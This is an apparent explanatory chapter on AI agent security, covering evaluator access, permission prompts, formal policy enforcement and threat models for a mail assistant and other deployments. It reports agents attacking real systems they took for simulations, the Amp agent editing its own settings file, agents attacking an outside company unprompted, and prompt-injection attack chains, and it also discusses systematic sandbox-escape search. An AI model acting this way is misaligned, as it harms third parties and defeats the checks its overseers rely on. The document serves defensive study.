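A test can also overstate the risk a model poses in ordinary use. A model asked to break into a network may be more willing to attack if it recognises the test. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems that it took for a simulation. An evaluator therefore has to find out how a model's belief that it is being tested affects each behaviour, and cannot assume that every measured rate is too low.

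### Black-box, white-box and embedded access

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. This protects the developer's secrets and lets many evaluators take part. But the evaluator cannot easily tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test, and cannot rule out a hidden backdoor.

White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's weights and internal activity. The evaluator can look for patterns that appear when the model recognises a test, suppress them and run the test again. It can also train the model further to check whether the model is hiding an ability. These methods give stronger evidence than the model's outputs alone, although some backdoors may escape even an inspection of the weights. The evaluator still depends on the developer to disclose how it trained the model and how it uses the model.

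Embedded evaluators work inside the company whose models they evaluate. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting them after a series of incidents with the companies' agents. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company deploys its models. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem that the developer left out of its logs, or learn that an earlier version had failed a test, neither of which white-box access to the finished model would reveal.

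Later that month, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR.

Greater access makes evaluators more dependent on the company that grants it. Anthropic chose Faculty, which Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Accenture has also had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but Anthropic would still control their access.

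Evaluators' right to publish is also in dispute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

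Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, would need Anthropic's approval to publish if Anthropic counts it as a new firm. OpenAI said it does not ask to approve the full text, but removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

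Developers have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator could take them to a competitor, but judging a risk may require the same details. If a developer can remove a finding without leaving a trace, a report that mentions no problem is weak evidence that the evaluator found none. Readers could judge a report better if it listed the access the evaluator requested but did not get, the tests it could not run, and the subject of each redaction.

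## People and written policies as trusted components

A reference monitor can only enforce the policy it has. Suppose the mail assistant's gateway treats every address in the company's domain as internal. It will then let a contract go to an internal mailing list whose members include a former contractor. The contract leaks even though the gateway worked correctly. By the worst-behaviour test, the written policy is therefore in the TCB, along with the person who wrote it and anyone who can change it.

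*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the policy as part of the TCB for this reason. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, treat it as an assumption instead. Their monitor, FORGE, checks an agent's actions against written rules, and its guarantee holds only if those rules faithfully represent what the user wants. The guarantee also does not cover policies that let the agent change the policy itself.

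### Permissions for one GitLab issue

A phone app's developer chooses its permissions in advance, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent's task may not exist until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it should have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

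The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent still has to read the page but no longer has to write on it. If the system only adds permissions and never removes them, a hostile comment on the issue could still make the agent post comments. The system could instead clear the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request, which is secure, but the agent loses everything it had learned. If the agent keeps its context, text that strangers wrote on the issue may influence which new permissions the system chooses.

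Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing policies in a language that supports formal reasoning, so that software can calculate how each new policy changes the agent's total privileges. This calculation would reveal the leftover permission to comment, but not whether the user still wanted the agent to have it.

### Translating instructions into formal rules

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. One of its rules is

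Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

This rule blocks an action if it sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. Other rules establish the last two conditions by tracing the action back through every message and tool result it depends on. Evaluating the rules always produces a single answer, and engineers can check them for contradictions before anyone uses them.

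Few users could write such rules, so researchers want software to translate ordinary instructions into them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation, called mutual entailment. If N is the instruction in natural language and P is the formal policy, then for every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s.

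A program can compute the right-hand side, but the left-hand side needs interpretation. "Do not send sensitive documents outside the company" leaves unclear whether a subsidiary counts as outside, or whether a published press release becomes sensitive when someone saves it in a confidential folder. Two careful readers could disagree, so there is no complete set of correct answers to compare the policy with. Any automatic procedure has to guess here, and nobody can yet certify that a translation meets the criterion.

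The paper divides the problem into three parts. Somebody has to define terms such as "sensitive" for a particular system. Researchers also need to find restricted forms of instruction and policy that software can compare more reliably. Finally, a translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can differ from the instruction, and should be able to update the policy as the task changes. A company can do some of the first part by listing its sensitive folders by hand, but that list is then in the TCB too.

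Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to do the translation, then check that every requirement in the instruction has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the instruction. These checks catch missing and invented rules, but the gateway's rule about internal addresses could pass both because it corresponds to a real requirement, even though it is wrong about the mailing list.

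Written policies often omit necessary rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites AgentSpec, a system whose model-written rules covered only 70.96% of the necessary constraints. If a policy needed ten rules and each had an independent 71% chance of being included, the policy would be complete about 3% of the time. If the monitor refuses actions that no rule covers, a missing permission stops useful work, and if it allows them, a missing prohibition can cause a leak.

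FORGE's own tests mostly measure how well it enforces rules, rather than how accurately those rules translate a written policy. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. A test on airline customer service gives better evidence of the quality of the rules. The researchers translated a long written policy on bookings, cancellations and refunds into Datalog, and the agents' success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Badly translated rules would probably have lowered it. But the airline's policy was fixed, so there was time to check the translation, whereas an agent told to comment on an issue needs a policy within seconds.

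### How often people catch a dangerous request

Many systems leave the difficult decisions to the user. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions. They argue that people are indispensable because only users know what they want. For example, an employee may know that a client should not receive a contract until Friday, and no model can work that out if nobody has written it down. This is a good reason to ask the employee, but she may not read the request.

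Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Measuring how often users wrongly approve a command requires planting one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in Anthropic's Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

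| Number of dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. Adding a person after a classifier may therefore help less than their separate error rates suggest.

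Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more attentive.

Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Prompting them less often would therefore help, but even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

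Reviewers may become less careful without noticing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approved by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. These answers may understate the problem, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users are often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

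Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. In the mail assistant, a "Send reply" button would be just as uninformative without the recipient and the list of documents.

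### Standing rules and automatic checks

Users could make their decisions in advance instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another left the decisions to a model, and the third began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

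The group with rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the model. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when an action came up. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The 35 people with four rules each faced 245 unrequested actions in total and let 60% of them through. The group that had to approve each action must have let through roughly 40%, far less than the 86% in Anthropic's study. The two studies had different tasks and participants, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much. A person's error rate therefore has to be measured in the job they actually do.

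*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes how a company could measure whether reviewers really check an agent's proposals before approving them. The company records how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also plants proposals with serious errors, which the system blocks even if the reviewer approves them. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company describes in its policy.

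In August 2026, Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

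In their April count, Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and cited this as evidence that people are necessary. Anthropic's decision weakens that evidence, but the classifier's mistakes support their argument about intent. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

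Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given the company's own figures, this advice makes sense only if the reviewer is much more careful than the average tester.

### Insiders and two-person authorisation

Besides users, the TCB includes administrators and some of the model provider's employees. An administrator can make a policy too permissive by mistake, or change it on purpose so that a contract can be leaked. An employee with access to the model's weights might copy them, then practise attacks on the private copy until one worked, without the provider noticing. Someone who steals that employee's password can do the same.

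Two-person authorisation, a form of separation of privilege, requires a second person to approve a sensitive action such as changing a policy or copying weights. Suppose a company has 20 administrators, and each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that they are dishonest or their account has been stolen. If any administrator can change the policy alone, there is about an 18% chance that at least one compromised administrator could abuse it. If a change needs two administrators, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 1.7%.

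That improvement depends on the second person really checking. If honest colleagues caught only 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the risk would still be about 16%. The requirement works better for changes that are rare and easy to understand, because reviewers have time to ask why a colleague wants the change. It also fails if one account can approve as both people, or can switch the requirement off.

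The research organisation RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for AI developers, according to the attackers they should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional attackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
5. Those organisations' highest-priority operations.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended one of these security levels for each of several dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its protections for Claude Opus 4 included two-person authorisation for access to the weights. A security level is a target, so a developer that adopts level 3 still needs evidence that its controls would stop an insider.

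### Whether a person shrinks or enlarges the TCB

Adding a person can shrink the TCB. For example, requiring the employee's confirmation keeps the model, the provider and the document store out of the TCB for preventing unauthorised sending. An attentive employee with a clear display may be easier to assess than a large model and another company's data centre.

The opposite argument is that trusting a person also means trusting whatever that person relies on, such as the model if an employee relies on its summary or explanation. People also give away their authority to save time. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Wang and colleagues note that such clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product has a sound way to narrow it again.

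Which argument is right depends on what the person can do. If employees can only refuse actions that the gateway's rules already permit, their mistakes cannot cause anything the rules forbid, and the TCB for those rules stays the same. Employees who can release something the rules would otherwise block are in the TCB for the rules they can override. The company could let employees approve releasing contracts but make its ban on sending payroll files absolute. An auditor who legitimately needed those files would then have to wait for two administrators to change the policy.

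## Threat models for deployed AI systems

Before the company can decide which of the mail assistant's rules an employee may override, it has to know what each rule protects against. A threat model records this. It states what a system's owner wants to protect, from whom, with what abilities, and under which assumptions. Writing one usually takes six steps:

1. List the assets. The mail assistant's include the internal documents, the gateway's passwords and the authority to send mail in the company's name.
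2. Draw a data-flow diagram, with a box for each program, data store and outside party, and an arrow for each flow between them.
3. Mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.
4. List the attackers and their abilities: what each can read and change, how often each can try, and how much each knows about the defences.
5. At each crossing, work out what each attacker could do, choose a safeguard, and name the component it relies on.
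6. Write down the assumptions and the residual risk.

An assumption is something the analysis takes for granted, for example that the gateway's operating system works. Residual risk is the harm that can still happen when every assumption is true. For example, an employee might knowingly approve a release that turns out to be unwise. Someone with enough authority should explicitly accept that risk.

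In an ordinary program, a data-flow diagram can show which inputs affect which outputs, but any text in a language model's context may influence any tool call. If an assistant reads four sources of text and has five tools, the analyst has to consider 20 routes from a source to a tool, and each new tool adds four. A gateway lets the company check all of these routes in one place, though it does not reduce their number.

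In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five kinds of attacker on agents: an outsider who uses the agent normally, someone who controls content it reads, someone who tampers with its software or model, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service it relies on. They also represent each attack as a chain of steps. In one chain for the mail assistant, a stranger sends an email, a search retrieves it, the model follows its instructions, and a tool call sends a contract. Breaking any step stops the attack, so the company can look for the step that is easiest to block reliably.

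### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg proposed in 1999. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). An analyst considers these six threats for each part of the diagram. This works well for the gateway, the login system and the mail server.

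STRIDE works less well for the model. In a prompt injection, text in a stranger's email is written to look like an instruction, and it leads the agent to change its plan and use permissions the stranger lacks. The attack could therefore count as spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege. But the usual remedies for those threats do not stop it, because the email does come from the stranger, nobody altered it in transit, and the agent has permission to use the mail tool. Investigators can use logs to prove that the agent sent a message but not to identify which text led it to do so. STRIDE also has no category for a summary that is wrong by accident.

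### What current guidance adds

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a checklist for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the entries to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. The table below applies the list to the mail assistant.

| OWASP entry | Example in the mail assistant | Nearest STRIDE threat |
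| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | A stranger's email makes the agent look for contracts | Several |
| Tool misuse | The agent deletes a folder with a tool meant for sorting mail | Tampering |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A leaked password gives the agent another department's files | Elevation of privilege |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the search tool contains malicious code | Tampering |
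| Unexpected code execution | Text in an attachment makes the agent run a script | Elevation of privilege |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false "preference" copies later reports to an outsider | Tampering |
| Insecure communication between agents | A message falsely claims to come from the finance team's agent | Spoofing |
| Cascading failures | One wrong label spreads through several automated steps | None |
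| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades an employee to approve a bad release | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent sends out a document to finish a task, though nobody asked it to | None |

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. SC Media adds that each of their actions may look legitimate by itself. A gateway that checks one call at a time could therefore miss the malicious pattern across calls.

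OWASP (2026) has also updated its list of risks for applications built on language models and mapped it to the list for agents. Prompt injection is still first, and excessive agency, meaning too much freedom to act, is third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. These rankings draw on incidents at many organisations, so a company whose assistant never reads outside text can reasonably rank the risks differently.

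NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks from AI agents into attacks through data, deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to the request, argues that an agent can be a threat without being misaligned, because it often behaves differently when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. One successful test of an agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on its next run.

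NIST has also begun adapting identity standards to agents, which would help against spoofing and repudiation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) introduces ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity that is traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle.

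NIST's detailed controls for agents are also unfinished. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST started an initiative on agent standards early in the year. But in October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed agents only as a proposed use case, and the only available outline was for predictive AI.

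The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool makers, outside services and users, and recommends that guidance for each group cover the layers that group controls. A threat model can apply this division by naming an owner for every safeguard.

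The Forum also recommends considering the "lethal trifecta", Willison's term for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Together, these let an attacker steal data. The mail assistant has all three. The Forum suggests limiting the danger by letting such an agent read only mail from trusted senders, reducing its access to the inbox, or letting it send only to approved recipients.

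### Where the guidance disagrees

NIST and the Forum agree that a company should not rely only on detecting attacks or on the model's own restraint. Sources agree less about where to enforce the rules. The Forum considers the harness a natural place to enforce them because the agent's actions pass through it. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends using the harness to guide the agent but enforcing security below it, because a layer that developers can easily modify cannot reliably protect its own rules. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it develops a product for that lower layer, but the conclusion is supported by an attack in which the coding agent Amp edited its own settings file.

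The Forum and NVIDIA also disagree about classifiers. The Forum suggests adding them to fixed rules, because the rules alone may not balance security and usefulness well enough. NVIDIA would let a risk score reduce an agent's permissions but never extend them. By that standard, Anthropic's Auto Mode gives its classifier too much authority, because a command can run without the user's approval once the classifier passes it. NVIDIA's rule is safer, but it would stop a lot of ordinary work in a system like KAIROS, which relies on a model to approve unclear cases.

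Sources also disagree about what counts as an agent going out of control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, US agencies that now have to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they are not control incidents. OWASP's category of rogue agents, by contrast, includes compromised ones.

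Parnes (2026), who works for a security vendor, criticises the agencies' definition in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving out prompt injection and outside victims. The complaint about victims is only partly fair, because one of the ten recommended practices is to coordinate with affected parties. The complaint about prompt injection is stronger. Nobody can reliably tell which words in the context led to an action, so responders may not know for days whether an agent was following a hidden instruction. They need to stop the agent and preserve the evidence either way. Knowing whether it was following one becomes useful later, when the developer has to decide whether to retrain the model or restrict what it reads.

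### The mail assistant's completed threat model

The table below covers document secrecy and unauthorised sending. It adds two boundaries to the original six, one where outside software enters the gateway and one where administrators change its rules.

| Boundary | Attacker | Component relied on | Safeguard | Remaining assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside sender to context | Anyone who can send an email | Gateway's record of what the model has read | The gateway treats later output as untrusted | Employees do not paste strangers' text into their own requests |
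| Document store to context | An employee, or an outsider whose text reached the store | Document labels | The gateway restricts release according to the labels | The labels are correct |
| Company to model provider | The provider's staff, or an intruder there | Provider's chips and inference server | Encryption, and attestation if available | The chips' keys are secret, and the attested software does not copy documents |
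| Model output to gateway | A stranger whose text the model follows, or the model itself | Gateway and sandbox | The gateway checks every tool call | The agent has no other way to send data |
| Gateway to approving employee | The same attackers, using a misleading draft | User interface and employee | The interface shows the recipient and the gateway's list of documents | The employee reads both |
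| Gateway to outside mail servers | Someone who controls the recipient's account | Mail tool | The tool sends only the approved message to the approved address | The address belongs to the intended person, who keeps the message private |
| Software suppliers to gateway | Someone who publishes a malicious update | Packages inside the gateway | Engineers approve exact versions and delay updates | Someone finds the malicious code during the delay |
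| Administrators to gateway's rules | A dishonest administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password | Administrator accounts and written policy | Two people approve each change | The second person checks the change |

The provider is mainly responsible for protecting documents on its own machines, and the company for the other safeguards. The weakest assumption is probably that employees read what they approve, given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. The company can use planted drafts to measure how often its own employees read what they approve.

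The table does not cover whether summaries are true because no safeguard can fully replace the model in ensuring this. The company can record this as a residual risk and limit the damage, for example by forbidding employees to make payments based on a summary alone.

### Four other deployments

Deployments can have different assets and attackers, and therefore different TCBs. In the table below, the policy for the chatbot and the in-house model is to keep documents secret. The coding agent's policy is to keep the developer's keys secret, and the research cluster's is to keep experiments from affecting outside systems.

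| Deployment | What moves into the TCB | What moves out | Main new source of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted chatbot without tools | Provider's website or app | Company's gateway, mail tool and document store | Intruders in customers' chatbot accounts |
| Open weights run in-house | Company's own inference server and the program that loads the model | Model provider's machines and staff | People who alter the model file or practise on their own copy |
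| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Editor, extensions and other programs that act on project files | Mail gateway and document store | Authors of code, packages and bug reports |
| Laboratory's research cluster | Package services, network controls and the set-up of outside tests | Mail gateway and document store | The model under test |

An employee can paste a contract into the hosted chatbot without the company's gateway checking it. The model is outside the TCB for secrecy only if the chatbot cannot search the web or load external images, since either could leak part of the contract.

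If the company runs an open-weight model in-house, it no longer has to trust the provider with its documents. But it loses the provider's monitoring, and an attacker can download the same weights and use the model's internal values to search for a successful prompt injection. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the gateway enforces secrecy whatever the model does. It may make the system less safe if the company relies on the model to refuse malicious instructions.

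A coding agent is easier to secure if its machine contains nothing valuable. In the least restrictive of NVIDIA's four security profiles, the agent works with disposable data and has no production credentials. Attackers then cannot steal production keys by taking over the developer's editor, so the editor is outside the TCB for the secrecy of those keys. The editor is still in the TCB for the integrity of the code, because the agent could plant a flaw that later reaches customers.

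On the research cluster, many of the assets at risk belong to other people, and the model may run without a commercial product's safeguards. NVIDIA puts such runs in its strictest profile, which blocks communication by default and automatically quarantines an agent that misbehaves. The US agencies likewise recommend single-use machines and a monitored gateway that allows only approved network connections.

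### Whether the model belongs on the list of attackers

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five attackers, all of them people, who may exploit the model's weaknesses. It is disputed whether the model itself should also be counted as an attacker, even when no outsider is involved.

A threat model that lists only people as possible attackers can make an internal system look safe when it is not. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked another company without an outsider telling them to. If nobody hostile can send text to a research cluster, designers using such a threat model may see little reason to control what its agents send out.

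The lethal trifecta has the same gap. An agent with access to private data and an outside connection, but no exposure to untrusted content, lacks one of the three capabilities. It can still leak the data if the model itself misbehaves.

Listing the model as an attacker in a threat model means assuming that it can search systematically for weaknesses, without making any claim about its intentions. Treating unwanted behaviour as random error can greatly underestimate what a capable agent could do. Suppose one of 1,000 possible routes out of a sandbox is open. An agent that tries a random route by mistake in 1% of its actions finds the opening about once in 100,000 actions, whereas one that tries each route in turn finds it after about 500 attempts on average.

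Assuming that the model is hostile for every property would be expensive, and for some properties it would make the system unusable. If a company assumed that the model was hostile even when summarising, for example, employees would have to check every summary themselves.

Under this assumption, the company also could no longer count on a second copy of the model as a guard, because the two copies might cooperate. It would instead need fixed rules, human approval or a different model, which could slow the work or block legitimate tasks more often.

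The mail assistant already bears most of this cost for secrecy, because its gateway has to check tool calls that a stranger may have influenced. An internal assistant that reads only employees' documents might need new controls. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 million leak without an outsider's involvement, preventing that leak would be worth at most about $1,000 a year. For a research cluster with a 10% annual chance of causing $50 million in damage, the limit would be $5 million a year. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the same assumption can justify very different spending.

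### Laboratories' threat models before and after summer 2026

Some laboratories had considered hostile models well before summer 2026, mostly in policies on future, more capable systems. For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 proposed automated monitoring for models that might be able to use reasoning to evade human control.

Guidance on agents already in use gave the possibility less attention. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described agents inside an organisation as potential insider threats, a term it defined to include unintentional harm. But it concentrated on prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools, all of which involve an outside attacker. It added that safeguards against these attacks might help when an agent misunderstands a harmless request.

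After the summer's incidents, published advice put more emphasis on the model itself as a possible threat. NVIDIA recommends treating the model and its harness as untrusted because either may be "mistaken, compromised, or adversarial". National Law Review reports that the US agencies advise laboratories to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. OpenAI's redesigned research environment is consistent with that advice.

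Parnes counts about 30 disclosures by laboratories between July and October. The count partly reflects closer searching, since Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing old test runs. NVIDIA notes that the summer cases it discusses involved agents that worked for long periods with reduced safeguards. These cases are therefore strong evidence for listing the model as an attacker on a research cluster, but weaker evidence for doing so in an ordinary office product.

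A company that lists the AI model in its threat model should also state which abilities it assumes the AI model has, including whether several agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did.
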